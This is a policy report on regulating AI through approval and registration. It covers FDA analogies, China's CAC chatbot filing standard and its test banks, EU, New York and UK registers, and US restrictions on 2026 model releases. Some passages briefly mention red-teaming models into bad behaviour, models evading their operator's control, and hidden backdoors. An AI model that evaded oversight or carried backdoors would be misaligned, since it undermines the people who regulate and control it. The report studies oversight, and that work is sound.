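Recalls also cover only the faults that somebody noticed and acted on. If a program misses a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, there may never be a report. *From model failure to system harm* discusses 266 reports about machine-learning devices, of which 16% described actual harm. According to the review, however, such reports cannot show how common harm is. Healthcare Brew cites another review, which found that programs with strong results before release often did worse in varied clinical settings. The recall studies show that clearance lets some faulty devices through, and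 they suggest that more clinical testing would catch some of these faults. They cannot show how many patients clearance has protected, because no comparable group of AI devices went on sale without it.

### Why frontier models are a poor fit

Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell ask what made approval work for medicine. They define approval narrowly, as compulsory testing combined with an official's power to refuse a product based on the results. Companies run the tests properly because they cannot sell without them, and the results give officials grounds for a decision. A drug company also expects to bring more products to the same officials, so it has a reason to keep their trust.

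This arrangement relies on certain features of medicine. A drug is a specific molecule, the same for everyone who takes it. Regulators know many of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and have established ways to measure them. A company can hardly hide a clinical trial from the hospitals and statisticians who help to run it. It would also struggle to sell an unapproved drug widely, because insurers would not pay for it.

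A frontier model is harder to define as a product than a drug is, because developers and customers keep altering it. This makes it harder to decide what needs approval and to learn from experience. Regulators can combine reports from thousands of patients who took the same drug, but reports about many altered versions of a model may concern different faults. A model that is refused approval can also still be stolen, whereas a drug that is refused approval usually harms no one.

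Carpenter and Ezell's next objection concerns harms whose probability nobody knows. Regulators can describe some of these harms but cannot say how likely they are, and nobody has thought of the others yet. The paper compares "red teaming", in which testers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour, with the stress tests that financial regulators used before 2008. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices and gave false comfort.

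Carpenter and Ezell stress that drug regulators work with large samples, but a tester can put a million questions to a chatbot, far more than the number of patients in any drug trial. The difficulty is knowing which answers are early signs of a catastrophe, and whether the test questions resemble the situations in which one might occur.

A drug mostly harms the people who take it, so each country can protect its own patients by refusing approval, but an AI model released in one country can be used to attack people in another. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules matter much more for AI than for medicine, especially since strict rules in one country may lead AI laboratories to move to another.

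Even the FDA has trouble enforcing companies' duties after approval. The paper cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. Bank supervision, another common model for regulating AI, involves more than 60,000 examiners in the United States. AI developers face far less scrutiny, and many are reluctant to share information about their models.

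Despite these problems, Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval, which they consider more plausible if frontier training remains so expensive that only a few companies can afford it. Those companies would need huge data centres, whose owners could report large training runs to a regulator. Better tests and experience with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, could supply other conditions that approval needs.

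The FDA's powers grew in stages. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but not block them beforehand. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962, by which time scientists had better methods for clinical trials. European countries at first asked for less evidence but later moved towards the American standard, so lax rules do not always displace strict ones.

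Carpenter and Ezell concede that gradual learning is a poor plan if society cannot recover from the first serious accident. Their argument is strongest against copying the FDA's methods immediately, and the agency's difficulty with chatbots supports it. It is weaker as a reason to wait, because some of the conditions they list, such as inspectors and routine access to test results, exist in medicine partly because the law required them.

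### Does approval cost lives through delay?

Critics of the FDA also object that its officials will always be too cautious, even if the agency's tests are perfect. If officials approve a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and the officials take the blame, but if they delay a good one, the people who die do not know that it would have saved them.

The critics' favourite example is beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart. Doctors in Europe could prescribe several in the 1970s, while the FDA held most of them back. The critics often say that the delay caused about 10,000 deaths a year among Americans who had survived a heart attack.

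The drugs work. In a Norwegian trial of timolol, published in April 1981, 98 of 945 patients on the drug died, compared with 152 of 939 on a placebo, or about one life saved for every 17 patients treated over roughly a year and a half. The American Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which reported the following year, found a smaller benefit from a similar drug, propranolol. Over about two years, 7.2% of patients on propranolol died, compared with 9.8% on a placebo, or about one life saved for every 38 patients treated. For the delay to have caused 10,000 deaths a year, it must have kept about 170,000 patients a year from taking the drug, based on the Norwegian figures, or about 385,000, based on the American ones. The first number is conceivable, but the second would require almost every eligible patient to have taken the drug if it had been available.

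The estimate also depends on when the delay began. The FDA approved timolol for heart-attack survivors in November 1981, less than eight months after the Norwegian results appeared. The critics count from the mid-1970s, when the most prominent evidence came from a large trial of practolol. That drug damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use. Propranolol had been on sale in the United States for other heart conditions since the 1960s, so doctors could already prescribe it to heart-attack survivors. Its manufacturer could not advertise it for that purpose, which probably reduced its use. But the main thing missing was convincing evidence, which faster approval would not have supplied. The delay probably caused some deaths, though nobody has shown that it caused 10,000 a year for several years.

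Better evidence comes from 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers. Tomas Philipson and three other economists estimated in 2008 that the resulting faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had taken no more than 56,000. So slow reviews do harm. But the reform shortened the wait for a decision while keeping the required trials, which supports staffing an agency properly rather than abolishing approval. Deadlines are a riskier way to save time. Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA had approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems.

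Defenders of approval reply that the time is also used to gather evidence. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments that precede it, and that companies run more of these than they otherwise would. A trial published in 1991 shows why such evidence matters. Doctors had been giving encainide and flecainide to people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because the drugs made the heartbeat more regular. In the trial, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The FDA had already approved both drugs, and a public research institute paid for the trial. A requirement to test is therefore useful only if the test measures what patients care about.

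Approval can also deter companies from submitting bad products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial costs $100 million, an approved drug earns $400 million, and the trial passes 90% of drugs that work and 5% of those that do not. A company that privately gives its drug a 10% chance of working has a 13.5% chance of passing. It can expect to earn $54 million on average, which is less than the trial costs, so it will not run the trial. A company that gives its drug a 60% chance of working can expect $224 million and will go ahead. Without approval, both might sell their drugs. A count of refusals would not measure this benefit, because the first company never applies. For the same reason, it would not measure the harm from losing the one in ten such drugs that would have worked.

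Both replies are weaker for AI devices than for drugs. The 510(k) route often requires little clinical evidence, and Ren and colleagues could confirm a clinical performance study for only 505 of the 903 devices they examined. For frontier models, the cost of testing would probably deter few developers, because it is small compared with the cost of training and the revenue they expect. They would have more to fear from being refused approval after paying for training, or from months of delay while a competitor's model was on sale.

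## How does China's filing requirement work?

Officials in China have reviewed general-purpose chatbots before release since August 2023, on a larger scale than in any other country. The US FDA is still consulting on medical chatbots. China's national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reports in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that 1,245 generative AI services had completed the procedure by 31 October 2026. More than 700 million people in China, over half the population, were using generative AI by the end of June, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

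### The legal basis

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) first applied its filing requirement to algorithms that select and rank content. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) traces the requirement to rules from March 2022, which cover short-video feeds, search results and online shops. In January 2023 the CAC extended the requirement to software that generates voices, images and virtual people. Under both sets of rules, a company had to file only if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

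Rules for chatbots followed in July 2023, when the CAC and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August. Article 17 keeps the earlier test, so a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm under the 2022 rules if its generative service has "public opinion attributes" or a "capacity for social mobilisation".

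The article does not mention a pass mark or a review of the model itself. Officials developed these in practice, and Pi and colleagues describe two parallel tracks. In the first, a company files the algorithm behind a service through a website, and officials check that the paperwork is in order. In the second, which applies to large generative models, officials examine the substance through meetings and tests at the regulator's local office. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for these offline steps. Developers therefore cannot find out from the Measures what they must do to pass. Dean Ball made much the same complaint about the American framework in 2026.

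The Measures are also a departmental rule, which ranks below a statute. China has no general AI law yet, though the state planning agency said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on one, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

### Who files and who only registers

The Measures do not define "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation". Pi and colleagues write that in practice the filing requirement applies to every AI service open to the public in China, including chatbots, image generators and APIs that users can access, even if the developer is foreign. There is no compute threshold, so a small model goes through the same procedure as a frontier model.

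The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank can run a model for its own staff without filing it, and so can a laboratory that trains a very capable model and keeps it private. *Certified Safe* proposes almost the reverse, since the largest training runs would need permission and most small public chatbots would not go through the full procedure.

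The filing requirement also covers models that run on a phone. In July 2026 the CAC announced filings for seven of these services, and Merits & Tree lists Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI among them. etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) reports three more in September. A company cannot filter answers on its own servers if the model runs on the customer's phone, so the national standard requires a security module on the device. The module checks answers against a list of keywords, keeps logs, and updates the list when the phone is online.

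A company whose application directly calls somebody else's filed model, for example through a programming interface, only has to register the application with the regulator's local office. Pi and colleagues describe registration as a streamlined procedure, mainly for record-keeping, that doesn't require prior substantive approval. A travel agency could add a booking assistant this way. If the agency instead downloaded an open-weight model and retrained it, it would presumably need a full filing, because it would be doing more than calling a filed model.

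This division saves officials from reviewing the same model hundreds of times. But an application can add its own risks, since the travel agency may give the model new instructions or connect it to a payment system. Registration makes such a product easier to trace, because its operator has to display the name and number of the model it uses.

### From training data to a filing number

A company that has trained its own chatbot and wants to offer it to the public in China will probably work from the national standard GB/T 45654, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for large-model filings. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations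 that drafted the standard, so some of the companies it applies to helped set its pass marks.

The company starts with the training data. Before collecting text from a website, it must check a random sample, and it may not use the site if more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. It repeats the check after collecting the data and then filters everything that remains. It may use foreign data but must combine it with Chinese data in a reasonable proportion.

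The company also draws up a list of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it every week. The list must include at least 200 keywords for each of eight political and public-order risks, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. Once the chatbot is running, the company uses keywords and software to detect forbidden requests, and must suspend users who keep making them.

Next come the test questions. The company needs one bank of questions to see whether the chatbot produces forbidden content, a second bank of questions that it should refuse, and a third of questions that it should answer. It has to update the banks every month. The standard sets these minimum sizes and pass marks:

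| What the company checks | Minimum amount | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 listed risks |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
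| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300, from a bank of 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

A chatbot must answer 90% of the test questions acceptably, so it can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The 90% mark applies to the model's answers before any filter removes the worst ones, which makes the test stricter than it would be if filtered answers were scored.

A developer could easily pass the first refusal test by making the chatbot refuse anything about politics, but the chatbot would then fail the second, which allows it to refuse no more than 15 of the 300 questions. These must include questions on China's political system, beliefs, history and national heroes. The standard therefore penalises chatbots that refuse too many questions, which few Western proposals for approval do.

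The company writes all these test questions itself and has an obvious reason to choose easy ones. It has to submit the questions and its keyword list with the application, so officials can at least judge how demanding they are. The application also includes the business licence, the identity of the person responsible for the algorithm, a description of the data and the model's architecture, the rules for the people who label training data, and the self-assessment.

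The Hangzhou company applies to the regulator's office for Zhejiang province. Officials there discuss the documents with the company, test the chatbot and ask for changes, possibly several times. The filing is complete only when the CAC's national office accepts it. The company then receives a filing number, which it must display in the product, and the CAC adds the service to its published list.

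It is unclear how long filing takes. The 2022 rules give officials thirty working days to process a complete algorithm filing, but the large-model track adds rounds of consultation and testing before an application counts as complete. The CAC does not publish waiting times for that track. Consultants who sell help with filings estimate several months, but outsiders cannot check their estimates.

### What happens when the model changes

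If the information filed for a chatbot changes, the provider must report the change within ten working days. For an important update to the model, the standard calls for a new safety assessment that the company carries out itself. The standard does not require the company to wait for officials to approve the update, whereas makers of medical devices in the United States often have to.

The published lists suggest that most updates are not publicly recorded. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to only one filed service, although more than 1,100 were already on the list. In November 2025, Pi and colleagues found only two entries for DeepSeek, the first from June 2024, although the company had released many more than two models by then. Either officials review new versions without publishing anything, or developers can replace a model under an existing filing. If developers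 can do this, the public can learn much more from the review about the company's procedures than about the model now in use.

### Content and dangerous capabilities

The 31 risks in the standard mostly concern what a chatbot might say. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography, and spreading false and harmful information. Nine concern discrimination. Twelve are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, or violations of individual rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for services in fields such as medicine and finance.

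None of the 31 risks covers a model's ability to find and exploit flaws in software, help a novice make a pathogen, or evade its operator's control. An examiner might count instructions for an attack as promoting terrorism or endangering somebody's health, but the standard has no test of whether the instructions would work. It also has rules for companies to look for hidden "backdoors" in a model and watch for malicious inputs, but these protect the model from attackers and barely address what an attacker could do with it.

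The pass mark allows a 10% failure rate. That may be tolerable for rude or politically awkward answers, particularly if filters catch most of them later, but it would be far too high for working instructions to make a pathogen. A sample of 1,000 questions is also too small to catch rare failures.

Chinese companies do some work to prevent dangerous uses of AI, but apparently through monitoring after release. In July, Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) carried a CAC statement praising the developer MiniMax for detecting and blocking people who used AI to write viruses and phishing software.

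The regulator could add other tests to the procedure. Pi and colleagues describe it as an expandable infrastructure, to which the regulator has already added generative models and, in 2025, the labelling of AI-generated content. Tests of dangerous capabilities would be harder to add than another list of questions, because officials would need specialists who could spend days trying to draw out a model's abilities, and they would have to decide how much danger to accept. China's experience supports the claim that a government can make a very large number of AI services wait for permission, but it is poor evidence that the government could recognise a dangerous frontier model among them.

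### The growth of the list

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 completed filings at the end of 2025, 446 of them from that year. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives the official totals for August. Subtracting the July and August additions from those totals gives the June figures.

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
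|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

ABC Color points out that the totals do not equal the number of models or companies, since one company can file several services. The totals also do not show how many services are still in use.

Companies completed about 37 filings a month in 2025 and only 48 in January and February 2026 combined, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Since May they have completed 60 or more a month. Growing demand is probably part of the reason, because the number of users rose by about 100 million in the first half of 2026, from the 602 million that The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026) gives for the end of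 2025. But the increase in filings also began just after the CAC opened a campaign against unfiled models, which gave companies that had put off filing a reason to hurry.

Some local offices handle many more filings than others. In January, the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) claimed that the city had over 200 filed models, or 30% of the national total. Officials in Beijing have therefore seen far more models than officials in most provinces, and may well judge them differently.

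Pi and colleagues studied a much longer list. They read the official rules, guidance and application templates, and compiled the entries that the CAC publishes from time to time as Word documents, since the public has no searchable database. By November 2025 they had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations. About 67% of the entries, or roughly 3,900, were for generative AI services, and another 20% were for companies that supply generative technology to other businesses. Only 748 services had completed the large-model procedure by the end of that year, so most of the generative AI service entries must come from the simpler algorithm track.

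Of the organisations on this longer list, 76% had a single entry. Tencent had the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. As with AI medical devices in the United States, compulsory review has not limited the market to a few large companies. However, small companies can get help from several local governments, which pay subsidies for successful filings. Shenzhen has offered up to 1 million yuan per algorithm. These payments make compliance cheaper, but they also mean some local governments want the applications from their area to succeed.

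### App stores and the 2026 campaign

A company that skips the procedure risks a forced takedown, a fine and, in extreme cases, prosecution of the people responsible. Some app stores help the regulator find offenders. Pi and colleagues report that some have removed non-compliant apps and now ask for an algorithm registration number before they list a new one. Huawei added a check for generative AI filings to its store in 2026, according to Xinhua. A chatbot that few people can find or install is worth little to its developer, so this check may deter more companies than a fine would. The check works less well for websites, which don't need an app store.

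On 30 April 2026 the CAC announced a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists seven targets for the campaign's first phase, beginning with failure to file or register a model. The others include weak content filters, unsafe training data, missing labels on AI-generated content and poor security management of open-source models.

The CAC reported on 6 July that, in the first phase, local offices had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves). They had also acted against 26,000 accounts and taken down nine open-source datasets. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026) says that the authorities "removed" the 14,000 products, but the Chinese statement uses a broader word, *chuzhi*, which can also cover lesser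 measures such as an order to correct a fault. The CAC did not say how many of the products were unfiled.

According to the official lists, only 1,586 services and applications had completed filing or registration by the end of June, about a ninth of the number of products that the campaign dealt with in a few months. Many of those products may have been tiny, and some were probably legal services with a missing label. But unless unfiled products were only a small part of the total, many AI services must have reached the public without going through the procedure.

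A similar campaign dealt with over 3,500 products between April and June 2025, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The fourfold increase since then could mean that breaches became more common or that officials searched harder. The 2025 campaign also had different targets, concentrating on face-swapping, voice-cloning and missing labels. The OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), an automatically written entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that 2,400 apps were removed or penalised in what seems to be the second phase of the 2026 campaign.

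These figures show that the state can act quickly against thousands of products with the help of companies that control distribution. They also show that it relies on repeated campaigns to find products that the filing procedure missed. A country with less control over its app stores and internet platforms would probably miss more, and services run from abroad are even harder to act against.

### What the public record leaves out

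The CAC publishes a list of the services that pass its review, but not how many companies applied, how many it refused, how many gave up after the first meeting, or what changes it demanded. Nobody outside the government can therefore tell what share of applications the CAC rejects, or how often the review stops harmful chatbots or delays harmless ones.

The entries also omit the test results. Each gives little more than the names of the company and the product, the purpose and the filing number, so a reader cannot tell whether a chatbot scored 90% or 99%. Pi and colleagues say they could not observe how officials verify the technical documents, or whether the officials have enough staff to do so. Their study describes how the system is designed and does not try to measure whether it works. CSET's translators doubt that the stricter parts of the standard can be enforced, because Chinese developers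 compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

There is some justification for keeping the keyword lists and test questions secret, but withholding basic statistics is harder to defend. The CAC could publish the number of applications, the number of refusals and the typical wait without revealing any company's secrets, and other governments could then judge how burdensome the system is and how much it prevents.

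## What does registration without approval achieve?

China's internet regulator can keep a chatbot off the market by withholding its filing number. Most registers elsewhere give officials no such power.

An authority can gain a good deal from a register of AI products even if it doesn't approve them. Without one, its staff hear about products much as everyone else does, through press releases, complaints and the news. That is enough for a famous chatbot, but a program that ranks job applicants may run for years at a few hundred firms before any official hears of it. Suppose researchers find that one such program unfairly marks down people who have taken time off work. With a good register, officials could look up similar products the same day and write to a named person at each company, instead of first having to find out who sells them.

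A government can also prove a registration offence fairly easily. Its lawyers need only show that the law covered the company and that the company's entry is missing or false, whereas in a case about an unsafe model they have to show what the model did and often what the company knew. The company may dispute that the law covered it, particularly where the rule depends on training compute, which outsiders cannot measure directly.

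### What four schemes require

| Scheme | Who must act | What they supply | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification (Article 52) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evidence that the model meets the condition, usually its training compute | A list of the models |
| EU database (Articles 49 and 71) | Providers of most high-risk systems, and public bodies that use them | Contact details, purpose, data used, countries of sale and instructions | Most entries, but not those on policing, migration and border control |
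| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million | Names, addresses, major owners and three contacts | A list of the companies |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government departments and some other public bodies | A description of the tool, its purpose and its effects | Almost everything, apart from sensitive details |

The EU's two-week deadline for notification can fall before training ends. According to the AI Act's preamble, this is because companies reserve computing power well in advance and know roughly how much a run will use. The European Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. If the Commission classifies a model this way on its own initiative, the company must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

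The EU database covers systems that the AI Act treats as high-risk because of their use, such as those that help to choose job applicants, mark exams or decide who gets credit or public benefits. Providers register these systems themselves before selling them. A provider that considers its system exempt, perhaps because it only sorts documents for a human to read, must also register it and summarise its reasons. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the duty to register exempt systems, but the Council, which represents the member states, argued for keeping it. Without this duty, a company could decide that the rules did not apply to its product and leave no trace of the decision.

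Public authorities must also register their own use of a high-risk system, and they may not use one that is missing from the database. Private employers have no such duty, so a job applicant could find out that a hiring program exists but not which firms use it. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can read the entries on policing, migration and border control, which cover some of the uses that can do people the most harm.

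Companies don't have to register these systems yet. The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, postponed the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 49 does not require companies to register AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, but the other high-risk rules will apply to it from 2 August 2028.

### New York's register of companies

Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York State unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company must list only those who own at least 50%. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the model's ownership changes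 or the reported information changes materially.

The final text of the law, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires companies to register if they have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and their group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few customers would not have to register, however capable its model, though it would still have to report serious incidents.

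The law does not require the statement to describe any model. The company publishes that information in a report on its own website when it releases a model. The register will therefore give New York the names of a few companies that are already well known. The state gains more from the ownership records, a contact to telephone after an incident, and the fees, which pay for the office that supervises the companies.

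Registration opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), much as WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* had predicted in September. Companies have until 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, to register. Infobae names OpenAI and Anthropic among those that must register but does not name any company that has done so. The state does not have to publish its list of filers until the law takes effect, so outsiders may not learn who has registered before then.

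A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing. A full year of penalties would total less than 0.1% of the smallest covered company's revenue. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says the Attorney General can separately seek much larger penalties for missing documents and other breaches. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson would not explain how the state would act against a company that did not register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that, a week after registration opened, the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law.

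New York has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University, where more than 80 scientists will contribute to tests of advanced AI. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre is limited to studying what companies disclose publicly. Registration does not remove this limit, because a company can file a complete statement without giving anyone access to an unreleased model.

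### Britain's register of government algorithms

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers only tools that public bodies use. Departments could record them voluntarily from November 2021, and central government has had to do so since February 2024. Pi and colleagues explain that the duty applies to tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect people. The duty can cover quite simple software, and about a tenth of the registered tools sort cases by fixed rules.

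Each record has a short summary and a longer account of how the tool works, and anyone can search both online. A senior responsible owner is accountable for the accuracy of each department's records, but nobody outside the department checks them. The department also decides for itself whether a change is important enough to report. No statute requires departments to comply, so a department that ignores the scheme breaks government policy but not the law.

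The number of published records rose from fewer than ten in 2022 to roughly eighty in 2025, which could be most of the tools that qualify or a small fraction of them. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee complained in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 records by that January, almost a year after the scheme became compulsory. In the United States, three Stanford researchers found in 2022 that about half or more of the federal agencies they examined had not filed the inventory of AI uses that an executive order required.

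Auditors could estimate how many tools a register is missing by comparing it with a second list. Suppose they find 50 qualifying tools in government contracts, and 20 of them are among the register's 80 entries. The register covers 40% of the tools in the contracts. If it covers the same share of all qualifying tools, there are about 200 in total. The true number is probably higher, because prominent tools are more likely to appear on both lists.

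Records can also become outdated. The Hampshire and Thames Valley police forces published a record in 2022 for a tool meant to help officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse. Pi and colleagues found that it described the tool's data and 46 risk factors in detail, but lacked an impact assessment, which the forces had promised to supply before using the tool. By 2025 the forces had put the tool on hold but had not updated the record, and the researchers knew about the pause only from other sources.

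### Do registers only perform openness?

Some critics call registers of this kind "transparency theater" because an organisation can appear open while publishing descriptions too general to help anyone challenge a decision. A register may do harm if people trust a tool merely because it has an entry. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2022 that a reliable register would need regular reviews of its entries and some penalty for missing or incomplete ones.

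Pi and colleagues reply to critics by arguing that many entries with little detail can together show which departments use algorithms and for what. Campaigners have used the British records to investigate particular tools. Preparing a record can also change how an organisation behaves, because somebody has to find out what the tool does and take responsibility for the answer.

Patterns in the register are reliable only if it is reasonably complete. If departments can neglect it without consequences, the department with the most entries may just be the most conscientious about registering. The domestic abuse tool's outdated record misled readers about whether the forces still planned to use it, but without the record outsiders might never have known that the forces had promised an impact assessment.

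### A national registry of large models

A registry of large models would have far fewer entries than a register of government software, and a government could punish companies that did not register. In July 2023, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed one for the United States in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They argued that a government cannot regulate these models sensibly without knowing which ones exist and how their developers built them. Developers would give this information to a government office, which could later use it to write rules.

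Timing is the most persuasive part of their case. A registry can start before experts agree on what a model must do to pass, whereas an approval regime has to wait until someone has decided that. Hadfield also co-wrote a longer paper on registries in 2024. Pi and colleagues cite it for the idea of linking registry entries to incident reports, so that officials can trace a harm to a particular model.

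The United States had already tried something close to registration without approval. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about very large training runs and share the results of safety tests. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) observed that the order applied to systems more advanced than any that then existed. President Trump rescinded it within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026). Federal officials lost this source of information at about the time the first models were reaching the order's threshold. A state or national legislature can give a registry a more secure basis, as New York's has.

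Guha and colleagues were more cautious in their 2024 paper, which assessed four common proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They considered whether each would address the harm people were worried about, and whether engineers and officials could make it work. Disclosure requires developers to publish information, but readers may not understand it or be able to act on it. Registration gives similar information to an agency, which needs staff who can interpret it. Licensing and auditing both require an agreed standard of safety, and auditing also requires auditors who are free to report problems at the companies that pay them.

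A technically sound rule may also fail to prevent the harm it was written for. A fraudster could still use a registered model to write convincing emails. Sometimes one aim obstructs another, as when testers need data about people's race to check a model for bias but privacy rules discourage collecting it. Guha and colleagues therefore doubted that any of the four kinds of rule could address all the problems that people attribute to AI.

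They gave priority to supervising private auditors and to measures that help the government learn about AI's risks, especially reports of harmful events. This supports linking a registry to incident reports. Officials can use a registry to see which models exist, but they need incident reports to learn which ones fail. Without the registry, they may struggle to tell whether ten complaints concern ten models or one model inside ten products.

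A national registry, like an approval regime, would need a rule for when an altered model counts as new. New York largely leaves a similar question to developers, who must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

### When does a register become approval?

Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that China's algorithm register turned into a licensing system. The government designed it as a light requirement for services already in operation, he writes, but officials later withheld acceptance until models satisfied them on safety and ideology. He fears that an American review before release would expand in the same way, from cyberweapons to the political views expressed in a model's output.

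Registration can turn into approval, as it did in China, but that example doesn't show that it usually does. Chinese officials already had compulsory security assessments to judge. Britain made its register compulsory after more than two years, but government departments can still use a tool that has no entry.

The risk is greatest where a company cannot legally operate without an entry and an official can reject the entry or leave it unprocessed. The official can then stop the product even without formal power to judge its safety. In the EU database, the provider enters the information itself and does not have to wait for anyone to accept it.

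New York's law is more ambiguous. It bans large developers from operating without a current statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the office can also make rules. It might require test results and treat a statement without them as incomplete. The registration section sets no deadline for the office to object. A company could reply that the law requires it only to file a statement, not to have it accepted, and that the section lists only items about the company's identity, ownership or contacts. If the office did treat a statement as incomplete for lacking test results, courts would probably have to decide whether the law allows that.

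Other organisations can make a register stricter than its creators intended. Chinese app stores already ask for a registration number before they list an app, and an insurer or cloud company elsewhere could require one too. An unregistered product might then be almost impossible to sell, even though it would be legal.

Legislators who want to keep registration from turning into approval can fix the list of required information in the statute and make an entry valid as soon as the company submits it. Officials could still demand corrections and punish false statements. These limits would make it harder to add safety requirements later, which some governments may want to do as they learn more. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles, closely supervising how companies apply them, and probably moving towards more specific rules over time. A register could provide some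 of the information needed to write those rules. If a government then decides that it needs approval, it would do better to pass a law with published criteria than to keep lengthening the registration form.

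## How did the United States hold back AI releases in 2026?

No US statute requires developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. But in June 2026 the federal government kept new models from Anthropic and OpenAI away from most of the public. It used an export-control order against Anthropic, and OpenAI held back its model after officials asked it to. Each restriction lasted less than three weeks, but the government has not published the standard it applied in either case.

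### From Mythos Preview to an executive order

Anthropic itself made the first decision to hold back a model. In early April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which has powerful cybersecurity skills, and shared it only with selected partners. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that independent groups and companies confirmed some of the risks Anthropic described, and that federal officials saw both opportunities and threats for the government's own networks. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or help a criminal break into them, so releasing it in stages lets the bank start repairs first.

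On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that the White House was studying an executive order on such models. He said they would go through a process and reach the public "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). Taken literally, his words describe an approval regime in which developers would have to prove their models safe.

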